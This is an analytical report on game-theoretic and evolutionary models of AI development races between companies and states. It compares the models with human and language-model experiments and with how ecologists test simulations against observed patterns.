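The students saw their neighbours' earnings per link rather than in total, because the experimenters did not want to reveal how many neighbours anyone had. The experiment therefore did not test whether people copy hubs for their large totals. It resembles the supplementary simulations by Cimpeanu and colleagues in which hubs have no advantage. But the students ignored even the earnings they could see. They responded to what their neighbours had done, and mainly when they had just cooperated themselves. Showing them total earnings probably would not have changed this.

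Other experiments also found that network structure had little effect. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, arranged groups of 24 people in five networks, ranging from separate cliques to random links, and found no significant difference in how much people contributed to a common pool. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, revisited the 400-student experiment by Traulsen and colleagues and note that such experiments produce substantially less cooperation than the models predicted.

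Simulations can reproduce these results if the players do not compare earnings. Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, gave 10,000 simulated players the habits observed in an earlier experiment. Cooperation was equally common on a lattice, on a random network, on a scale-free network and in a well-mixed population. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, tested a range of update rules. When players imitated higher earners, the result usually depended on the network and did not match the experiments. When players repeated choices that had met their expectations, about 30% cooperated on every network. When players calculated their best response to their neighbours, they all defected on every network.

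The last result matters most for AI companies, which probably calculate more than teenage students with 20 seconds to choose a colour. Companies also study their competitors' profits, so they may be closer to the simulated imitators than the students were. But the hub effect requires companies to copy whoever earns the most in total, and it disappears among players who calculate, learn from their own results or react to their rivals' behaviour.

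In these experiments, the players could not choose their neighbours, whereas companies can enter and leave markets. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016) cites a summary of experimental evidence that people can sustain cooperation when the network can change. A company that can refuse to work with reckless partners can put pressure on them, which the race model on a fixed network leaves out.

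Hubs can also matter if the right people occupy them. In *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, people made offers to their neighbours, who could accept or reject them. Offers became fairer when the experimenters identified the participants who cared most about fairness and gave them the positions with the most links. This supports concentrating on a few well-connected players, but these hubs had influence because they could reject a bad offer, and nobody had to copy them. A large customer that refuses to buy untested AI would be a closer parallel than a large developer that sets a good example.

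## Do independently built race models agree, and what does agreement prove?

The tests so far changed one part of the basic race model at a time. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have built other race models from scratch. Most of these use far-sighted players instead of imitators and assume that a disaster hurts everyone, whereas Han and colleagues treat the risk as "personal" to the developer that takes it. If such different models led to the same advice, governments might have more reason to follow it.

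### Is it safer to know how strong your rivals are?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which each team makes one decision, its level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to its builder and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is the "enmity" between them. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

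Suppose none of n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, and one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the safety level and e is the enmity between teams. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so teams take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or more enmity.

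The paper also has formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the probabilities of disaster are:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is generally more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. If everyone's capability is public, even a very strong leader cuts corners when the runner-up is close behind. But with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 0.5, the risk is higher when capabilities are private (78%) than when they are public (67%).

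Extra teams usually increase the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than corner-cutting, because a larger field then makes a weak winner less likely. With μ at 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Armstrong and colleagues mainly recommend merging teams and reducing enmity, for instance through joint projects. They also see a case for secrecy in some races, but warn that it can undermine trust.

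Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, apply the same setup to two states and add luck. A state that is ahead by k wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where e is now the mathematical constant and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 6 and the two states are otherwise equal, a state that drops a tenth of its precautions raises its chance of winning from 50% to 65%.

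In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only if decisiveness is above 6. When states learn each other's capabilities, some laggards find out they are too far behind to compete, which makes the race safer, while others find out they are close, which makes it more dangerous. Luck weakens the second effect because corner-cutting no longer guarantees victory in a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore favour openness early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and see more reason for secrecy near the finish. They cite historical cases such as the missile race of the 1950s, in which the United States wrongly believed it was behind. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. These cases were chosen to illustrate the argument, so they don't test the model.

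### Races in which rivals can respond

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximizing firms would slow down without government intervention.

In their model, each firm can choose any speed from a complete stop to full speed and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a rate β, so a small lead brings only slightly higher profits.

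The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping level with safety knowledge. Suppose the hazard, or the rate at which disasters strike, is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace, so both prefer pacing together if λ is higher than that. But a firm whose rival will race whatever happens gives up growth of (1 − g)α by slowing down and still suffers from the rival's progress, so it will slow down only if λ is higher than (1 − g)α.

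With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, pacing cannot last. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not.

In much of the basic race model's dilemma zone, each firm does better by developing unsafely whatever its rival does, even though both would gain from safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, pacing is an equilibrium whenever it is better for both firms, because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. The firms may still get stuck in a race, but a government could end it by helping them coordinate, without making racing unprofitable.

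Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm can then build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside companies and track their unreleased models. Even with full disclosure, racing remains an equilibrium between the two cutoffs, and below the lower cutoff both firms prefer to race. With a constant hazard, such a race eventually ends in disaster, so the public would still need protection from firms acting in their joint interest.

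*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that choose when to deploy a risky technology and how powerful a version to use. In the model, making the technology safer can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose the powerful version has a 25% chance of causing a disaster and the cautious version 5%, and both states choose the cautious one. If engineers reduce the 25% to 15%, the states may switch to the powerful version, raising the risk they run from 5% to 15%.

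The same thing can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the example above, lowering the hazard from 0.6 to 0.4 makes pacing impossible. But if safety knowledge advances faster, with g rising from 0.5 to 0.7, the lower cutoff falls to 0.3 and pacing becomes possible again at a hazard of 0.4. A government that funds safety research would therefore want to know whether the research lowers the hazard of running ahead of safety knowledge or helps that knowledge advance faster.

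Stafford and colleagues also find that the effect of a close race depends on how hostile the rivals are. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard avoids the risky technology until it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it uses the risky technology while it is behind, and the risk falls when it catches up. Holding back a rival, for example with export controls on chips, could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous.

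### Crowded industries and large agreements

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that firms developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

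When the number of firms exceeds a threshold, they race even though each firm expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Suppose AGI is equally likely to go well or badly. If it goes well, its builder gains 100, and if it goes badly, every firm loses 200. A firm that builds AGI then loses 50 on average, but a firm that stays out while others build it loses 100, because it suffers in a disaster and has no chance of the gain. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026), his university's public policy school, that this gives AI companies a self-interested reason to call for regulation, since common rules would relieve the pressure on all of them.

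The policies in the paper include mergers, credible commitments to go slowly and a cautious public AI project. Limits on resources such as computing power are less reliable. In an industry with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can put more into both speed and safety.

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2022) presents an evolutionary model of agreements on AI ethics. The model does not build on the basic race model and has no prize for finishing first. Developers decide whether to take on the burden of following an agreement, and if too few do, the whole group risks a loss. Cooperation does best in small groups, when the burden is light and developers think failure would probably hurt them. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend starting with smaller groups and less demanding commitments.

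### Where the models agree

Competition or the cost of safety can make risk-taking attractive to an individual developer in every one of these models. A model of international competition from RAND, an American policy research organisation, likewise suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development. The models differ much more on what to do about it:

| Model | When risk-taking is attractive | Effect of transparency | Effect of more rivals | Main target of policy |
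|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic race model | Short races, unless disaster is very likely | Detection hardly matters in short races | More dangerous in short races | Developers in the dilemma zone |
| Armstrong and colleagues | High enmity, or capability matters little | Often more dangerous | Usually more dangerous | Number of teams and their enmity |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | High enmity and decisiveness | Public capabilities are safer than private ones unless decisiveness is high | Two states only | Disclosure, and laggards who might race |
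| Stafford and colleagues | High enmity and a capable laggard, among other cases | Not varied | Two states only | Depends on enmity and the laggard's capability |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Many firms | Credible commitments can help | More dangerous | Market structure and resources |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Low hazard, or a rival who is sure to race at a middling one | Makes pacing easier | Two firms only | Disclosure of internal progress |
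| LaCroix and Mohseni | Large groups, costly compliance, low perceived risk | Not a main variable | Cooperation is harder | Size and cost of agreements |

Researchers disagree about transparency partly because they ask different questions. Armstrong and colleagues model teams that learn each other's strength before making one irreversible choice, while Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can watch each other's progress and still change speed. A disclosure rule is more likely to help if companies can respond to what they learn about each other. It could make matters worse if all a company learns is that its rival is close behind, just before both release their products.

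In most models that vary the number of rivals, having fewer rivals makes the race safer. That result alone doesn't justify merging AI companies, because a government would also have to consider the effects on prices and the concentration of power, both of which Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

### Can false models confirm one another?

The biologist Richard Levins made the classic argument for believing a result on which several models agree. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The lies are the false simplifications that every model of a complicated system contains. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they still agree, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any of them.

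The argument from agreement needs three premises. Several models must give the same result despite different simplifications. They must be unlikely to agree by accident, so that the result comes from something they share. That shared feature must also be true of the real world.

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober (1993) doubted that agreement among models could show much. If we knew that one of the models was true, any result they all shared would also be true. But if all the models are false, they may agree only because they share a mistake. This objection applies to AI race models, since nobody thinks any of them is literally true.

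Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended the method in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010). They separate assumptions about the mechanism a model is meant to describe from assumptions that only make the mathematics manageable. If a result persists when modellers replace the mathematical assumptions, we can be more confident that the mechanism produces it, but we need other evidence to tell whether the mechanism operates in the real world.

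Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova replied in *Buyer Beware* (2011) that economists and biologists can rarely replace all the doubtful assumptions in their models. The models usually still share some of these assumptions, so they are not independent. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova regard agreement between models as a way to find hypotheses about causes, which still need to be confirmed.

We therefore can't infer much from the number of agreeing models until we know what they share. Suppose someone has no opinion on a yes-or-no question and thinks each of five models has a 70% chance of answering it correctly. If the models' errors are independent and all five agree, that person should be almost 99% confident in the answer. If a single shared assumption determines all five answers, they should be only 70% confident, as with one model.

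The race models are only partly independent of one another. Far-sighted players cut corners as well as imitative ones, so imitation alone cannot explain the result. The result also doesn't depend on private disasters or on the winner taking everything, since a small lead in Fudenberg and Koh's model brings only a small advantage. By the standard of Kuorikoski and colleagues, this is useful support. But the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues generalizes that of Armstrong and colleagues and turns into it as decisiveness becomes infinite, so the two should not count as separate evidence. Both papers on international races also share an author, Trager.

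Most of the models also share the assumption that a developer loses when a rival gets ahead. Removing this assumption shows how much depends on it:

- In the basic race model, the dilemma zone of a short race disappears if the loser gets half the prize.
- In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states take full precautions as enmity approaches zero.
- In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two cutoffs meet as β approaches zero, so firms no longer get stuck in a race that both would rather avoid.

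LaCroix and Mohseni reach a similar conclusion without this assumption, but they still assume that responsible development burdens the developer and benefits everyone.

The agreement is thus good evidence that if safety is costly and one developer's success hurts the others, developers have a reason to take more risk than is good for them as a group. It is not evidence that either condition holds in the AI industry, because the modellers assumed both. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, whose authors include Han and Lenaerts, who also worked on the basic race model, acknowledges that existing models "largely focus on winner-takes-all and AI arms race scenarios", although it also describes AI development as often "winner-takes-most".

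The agreement probably also reflects some selection, because researchers who set out to model an AI race have usually already decided that the conflict between speed and safety is worth studying. A model in which safety work makes companies faster, by catching faults before they become expensive to repair, would test the agreement harder than another model in which safety work slows them down.

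## Do people and language models play the race as predicted?

People who play the race for money do not behave as the evolutionary model predicts at its usual settings. Language models don't either, and they differ so much from one another that it is hard to generalize about how they play.

### A race for £2

The evidence on people comes from the experiment behind the four-strategy model. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, each of whom played one race against another participant. As in the model, unsafe steps were longer, but a winner who had taken them could lose everything. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The prize was 100 points, worth £2. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Players could see each other's last move, earnings, risk and position.

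Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles before the race, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe step 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. A calculation made for this report from the published effect sizes suggests that the true difference is unlikely to exceed about nine points in either direction.

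Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment after seeing that many participants started unsafe and then responded to their rival. Unsafe play averaged 64.0% in this treatment. Simple comparisons with the other two treatments give p-values between about 0.02 and 0.05, but this is weaker evidence than the registered test. The extra participants played between November 2024 and July 2025, after the others had finished, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment and 43% in the 90% treatment. The differences between treatments are no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex, choice of gamble and the influence of two players in the same race on each other.

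### How far off the predictions are

The table compares the participants' averages with four sets of predictions. The typical error is the root-mean-square error over the three treatments. All the errors and the fitted model's predictions are original calculations.

| Share of unsafe choices | Risk up to 10% | Risk up to 60% | Risk up to 90% | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, from round two | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | |
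| Model at its reference setting (β = 2, μ = 0.02) | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% | 45 points |
| Model with fitted values (β = 0.01, μ = 0.05) | about 87% | about 64% | about 36% | 18 points |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 9.5 points |
| Same average everywhere | 58.7% | 58.7% | 58.7% | 4 points |

At the reference setting, the model predicts a collapse in unsafe play between 60% and 90%, but people's play didn't change there. It predicts almost no change between 10% and 60%, the only range where people's play may have changed. The comparison unfairly favors the last row, because its one number comes from the data it is predicting. The coin flip uses none of that data and still predicts far better than the model.

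The averages are not perfectly comparable, because the participants' figures leave out the first round, the model's predictions include it, and Fernández Domingos and Han's own comparison uses medians instead of means. But the reference setting fits poorly whichever average is used, as long as people play about equally unsafely at 60% and 90%. The model predicts 98.0% and 1.9%, so at least one of the two predictions must be off by at least 48 points.

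### What the fitted values mean

To bring the model closer to the data, Fernández Domingos and Han set the mutation rate at 0.05 and lowered the selection intensity to 0.01. They describe this as weak selection with more behavioural noise. Selection is weak at this setting even though earnings over a whole race often differ by tens of points.

At the reference setting, someone who sees a strategy earning one point (2p) more copies it 88% of the time. At the fitted value, they copy it only 62% of the time even when the gap is 50 points. Converted into money, the reference β is 100 per pound and the fitted β is 0.5 per pound. Traulsen and colleagues measured 1.20 per euro among their students, so the fitted value is about a third of theirs and the reference value is roughly 70 times as high as theirs. The comparison is rough, because the students compared earnings from one round and the model's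 players compare whole races, but it clearly favours the fitted value. At the fitted mutation rate, one revision in 20 is random, still far below the one in two needed to reproduce the students' behaviour.

More realistic values do not make the predictions accurate. Fernández Domingos and Han write that the fitted model captures the qualitative pattern, including the "relatively small difference between the two higher-risk treatments". The calculation in the table does not support this. It uses their payoffs to find the mix of strategies at which copying and random trials balance in a very large population. At the reference setting, the same method reproduces the published predictions to within about 0.1 points. With the fitted values, it gives a difference of about 28 points between the two higher-risk treatments, where people showed none. The predicted difference is large because even slightly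 better odds of copying a successful strategy add up over many revisions. In a population of 100, the figures could shift by a few points, which would not close the gap.

Lowering β further would improve the fit, but only by bringing the model closer to random choice. At β = 0, all four strategies are equally common in the long run, so the population plays unsafe half the time.

Economists can make this kind of comparison with a measure called "completeness", which *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes as the share of the possible improvement over a naive prediction that a model achieves. If the coin flip is the naive prediction and the three observed averages are the best possible one, both versions of the race model score below zero.

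Matching an average by adding noise would also be weak evidence for the rest of the model. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated their own experiment with a large amount of random choice, the simulation matched how often the students cooperated. But the random choices produced the match, and who the players' neighbours were made almost no difference. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* models a game where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer. By contrast, it reports that raising the mutation rate made its simulation match human behaviour less well.

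A more basic problem with reading β as a measurement here is that each participant played one race and saw one rival, so nobody could watch several strategies and copy the most profitable. The experiment tests for the mix of behaviour that copying is supposed to produce, but not for copying itself. Grujić and Lenaerts let one group of players see what others had earned, hid this from another group, and compared how the two groups switched strategies. A race experiment could adapt this design to test copying by having participants play several races and showing one group the results of other pairs.

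### What people responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han's main findings come from exploratory analyses, which they began after their registered hypotheses had failed. The clearest finding is that people tended to follow their rival. In a regression that also included the player's own last move and position, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. For someone who would otherwise be unsafe half the time, the chance of an unsafe choice would be about 70%. People do seem to have this tendency, but the model's conditional strategies exaggerate it by copying the rival every time.

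The size of the tendency depends on the analysis. In the main analysis, a player who has just been safe and is level with the rival has 1.9 times the odds of making an unsafe choice if the rival's last move was unsafe rather than safe. In the registered type of analysis, which gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the odds are only 1.3 times as high (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent response to the last move may therefore come from some pairs choosing unsafe moves more often throughout.

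The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is more fragile. When both players' previous moves were safe, each extra step of lead lowers the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. The p-value is 0.048 if the analysis includes the player's first move, 0.113 if it leaves that move out, and 0.064 in the registered type of analysis. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate changes sign, so players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose the unsafe move again. This may be because people who prefer the unsafe move get ahead by taking it.

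The experiment also cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition, because every treatment included a rival. An unsafe round earned 1.4 points more than a safe one whatever the rival did, so some participants may just have wanted the extra points. Fernández Domingos and Han list the constant competition among the study's limitations, and they warn that the associations with earlier moves are not causal estimates. They also note that the race is short and has only two players, that the model's strategies are few and rigid, and that the risk falls only on the player who takes it.

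The most useful addition would be a treatment in which people develop the technology alone. If they also chose the unsafe step more than half the time, we would learn very little about races from the experiment.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, whose authors include both experimenters, had language models play the race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%, but its average barely changed with the risk, and its sequences of moves were unlike most people's.

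The language models also responded differently to risk. Gemini 3 Flash was unsafe in every round when the maximum risk was 10%, 72% of the time at 60% and 54% of the time at 90%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it was mostly safe at 60% too. Two safe players jointly earn more than two unsafe ones when the maximum risk is above about 13%, so Claude Opus 5 seems to have made the choices that earn the pair the most at all three levels. The evolutionary model also switches sharply from unsafe to safe play, but between 60% and 90%. Claude Opus 5 might play differently against a model that doesn't reason as it does.

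Each language model's behaviour also varied less than people's. The researchers grouped the 760 recorded sequences of moves by similarity and found 11 common patterns. Human participants showed all 11, while Claude Opus 5 stayed within two. At every risk level, individual people ranged from nearly always safe to nearly always unsafe. This variation is a problem both for using a language model as a substitute for participants and for the evolutionary model at its reference setting, where nearly everyone ends up behaving the same way.

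A model can make valid moves without understanding the game. In a check of 685 answers, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and looked up the payoffs of a single round without error. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison were not given this check. They may well understand the game much better, but we can't tell from their moves alone.

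Presenting the same rules differently could still change behaviour. Qwen played unsafe 52.0% of the time with the standard instructions and 60.8% with a card showing what each choice would earn, although the margins of error overlap. In another test, the researchers presented the game as eight different stories and replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Some stories changed Qwen's play when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. Qwen failed the comprehension test for this version, so the result shows sensitivity to wording rather than a change of strategy.

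Instructions about character had the largest effect. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested. People's attitudes to risk, measured before the race, had almost no relation to how they played. A simulation can therefore produce nearly any level of recklessness, depending on how someone describes the companies. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) is a newer simulation in which models play AI companies that divide their effort between research, safety and products. It bases its company descriptions on how real laboratories present themselves publicly. The descriptions contain no instructions about how to behave, but one includes the phrase "safety-research thesis". Anyone using such a simulation to forecast safety spending should first rerun it with the descriptions swapped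 between companies.

*Humans Are More Diverse* also reports races with three, four and five players. The basic race model predicts more unsafe development in larger groups. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe between 84% and 87% of the time at every group size. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed with the number of players, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

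### Language models as regulators

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had Mistral Large and OpenAI's GPT-4o play the game of users, developers and regulators from *Trust AI Regulation?*. In each simulation, one model took all three roles. In the evolutionary version, letting users see a regulator's record helps only if enforcement is cheap.

In one-round games, GPT-4o became more trusting and compliant if users could see the record, whether enforcement was cheap or expensive. With Mistral Large, the same change led users to distrust AI, developers to cut corners and regulators to stop enforcing, again at both enforcement costs. GPT-4o's behavior therefore matched the theory when enforcement was cheap, and Mistral Large's matched it when enforcement was expensive. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o became less cooperative, while Mistral Large often became more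 cooperative.

Buscemi and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the models' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes picked up from training data. They also warn that the results depend heavily on which model is used. Both models are now old, and newer ones may agree more. But a government that had tested a disclosure policy on one of these two would have reached the opposite conclusion if it had used the other.

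Other simulations suggest that the direction of an effect is sometimes more stable than its size. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play states that could attack or do nothing. The models differed widely in how often they started wars, but the main effects of changing the game appeared in all four. Adding states raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points overall. Agreement between models would not show that human leaders behave the same way, because the models learned from much of the same text.

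When people and language models play states in the same simulations, they often choose different actions. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students who represented countries and organizations in simulated crises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with human experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. They agreed on about half of 21 possible actions, and the paper advises against using language models for such decisions in the real world.

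### From players to companies and states

Losing the race leaves a participant £2 poorer but may bankrupt a company, so 56% should not be taken as an estimate of the share of AI companies that skip safety. *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) argues for using experiments to learn the direction of an effect, not its size. By that standard, the result most likely to apply to companies is that people tend to be less safe after a rival has been unsafe.

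Even this result may not carry over to companies, because participants saw their rival's choice after every round, while a company rarely knows how much testing a competitor has skipped. If companies respond as the participants did, making safety work visible would encourage more of it among careful developers, but would also reveal when a rival had started cutting corners. Because participants could always see each other's moves, the experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger.

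Companies and governments also decide in groups. Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, review mostly laboratory research and conclude that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts. Companies might therefore come closer than the participants did to the four-strategy model's equilibria, in which players are unsafe at 60% and start safe at 90%. This is a reason not to reject the model for companies based on the experiment alone, but it isn't evidence for the model. Having teams of three or four play the race could cheaply test whether groups switch from unsafe play at 60% to starting safe at 90%.

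People in power may not respond differently from everyone else. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) describes a meta-analysis of experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The effect of the treatment differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons. The comparisons may have missed some real differences, and political elites are not AI executives. Still, the result makes it harder to dismiss the race experiment just because its participants were ordinary people.

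If companies let language models make the decisions, a regulator would need to know how those models behave, whether or not they resemble people. The regulator would have to test the particular model with the instructions the company gives it, because both the model and its instructions can change the result more than the level of risk does.

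## How do ecologists test simulations, and could a race model pass?

Ecologists can seldom experiment on a whole forest or sea, so they often test a simulation by checking whether it reproduces several things people have already observed there. Some ecological models tested against real observations later informed decisions about fisheries and wind farms. Nobody has yet tested the basic race model this way, though experiments have put volunteers and language models in the place of AI companies.

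### Filtering models with patterns

Volker Grimm and colleagues described the method, pattern-oriented modelling, in the journal *Science* in 2005. A modeller first collects patterns observed at different scales, such as the routes of single animals and the rise and fall of a whole population. The modeller then builds several versions of the model with different rules and discards those that don't reproduce every pattern. The remaining versions have passed several tests, though they may still be wrong.

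Gallagher, Chudzinska and colleagues distinguish strong patterns from weak ones in *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling*. A strong pattern, which is usually quantitative, points clearly to the process behind it. A weak pattern could come from many different processes, but several weak patterns together can be at least as informative as a strong one. Suppose a modeller has 1,000 wrong versions of a model. A strong pattern that only 5% of them reproduce leaves 50. Five weak patterns, each reproduced by 40% of the versions, leave about 10 if matching some of the patterns doesn't make a version more likely to match the others. If the five patterns are all descriptions of the same observation, 400 versions remain.

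Unsafe development is a weak pattern for testing race models. All the independently built models can produce it, so observing that AI companies take risks would hardly help anyone choose between them.

Ecologists may have to add detail to a model to reproduce a second pattern, as they did with BEFORE, a model of beech forests. Natural beech forests in Central Europe are a mosaic of patches at different stages of development. A simple grid whose squares pass through the stages in a fixed order could reproduce the mosaic. But the stages also differ in vertical structure, such as how much grows beneath the canopy. To reproduce this too, the modellers had to divide the forest into height layers and let tall trees shade short ones.

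The richer model could then predict the age structure of the canopy and where exceptionally old and large trees would stand, neither of which its builders had considered while designing it. Both predictions agreed with observations from old forests. Grimm and colleagues value such predictions highly because nobody could have adjusted the model to fit the observations. The simple grid could not be tested this way because it contains no individual trees.

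A model can also match a pattern for the wrong reason. As a stand of young plants grows, some die and the survivors get bigger, so average plant weight rises along a typical line as the number of plants falls. Gallagher and colleagues point out that a model will reproduce this line if the modeller writes in a formula linking weight to density. The match is stronger evidence if each simulated plant has a position and competes with its neighbours for light, and the line results from that competition. The race model with fitted values has a similar weakness, because its better fit comes mainly from random choice.

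### Writing down what a model is for

Ecologists have two standards for documenting models. The first, ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), is a format for describing a model so that other people can understand and rebuild it. Grimm, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Theory for and from agent-based modelling*, list its seven elements, which include the order of events, the starting conditions and the input data. In the first element, "Purpose and Patterns", modellers state what the model is for and which observations it should reproduce. The modellers behind *LandS*, which simulates vegetation in places such as national parks, write in this element that field data can show whether the model gets stable plant communities right. They warn that its simulation of communities that appear briefly after a change in land use may not be realistic, so a park manager knows to be careful with those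 results.

The second standard, TRACE, covers the evidence that a model is good enough for its purpose. As Schulze, Müller and colleagues (2017) explain in *Agent-Based Modelling of Social-Ecological Systems*, modellers describe the quality of their data, how they tested the computer code, how sensitive the results are, and how much calibration it took to match the observations. They report separately how the model compares with data they did not use, and preferably did not know about, while building it. Readers can then see how much of a good fit came from calibration.

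Schulze and colleagues also examined 37 models of people and ecosystems. They found substantial gaps in modellers' evidence that their models represented reality well enough, and in their understanding of their own results. They note that independent predictions for a whole system are usually impossible, because nobody can run controlled experiments on it, know what will affect it in future, or wait decades for the answer. Race modellers have given much the same reasons for lacking data. The ecologists respond by testing the assumptions about individual behaviour and checking the whole model against several patterns.

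The basic race model would satisfy much of ODD because Han and colleagues publish their equations and parameter values. But the entry for observed patterns would be empty, and so would most of the TRACE entry on data.

### Shorebirds and porpoises

Shorebirds that winter on European estuaries feed on shellfish and worms when the tide is out. John Goss-Custard, Richard Stillman and colleagues built models in which each bird goes wherever it can eat fastest, and starves if it cannot eat enough. Deaths in these models result from many small decisions about where to feed, rather than from a crowding-dependent death rate entered by the modellers.

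In 1999 a barrage across Cardiff Bay in Wales flooded the mudflats where redshanks fed, and many of the birds moved to mudflats nearby. Goss-Custard and colleagues (2006) adjusted one parameter so that their model matched the birds' winter mortality before the barrage, then removed the lost mudflats from the simulation. The model predicted that mortality would rise by 3.65 percentage points, and the observed rise was 3.17. Parliament had approved the barrage years earlier, so the study did not influence the decision.

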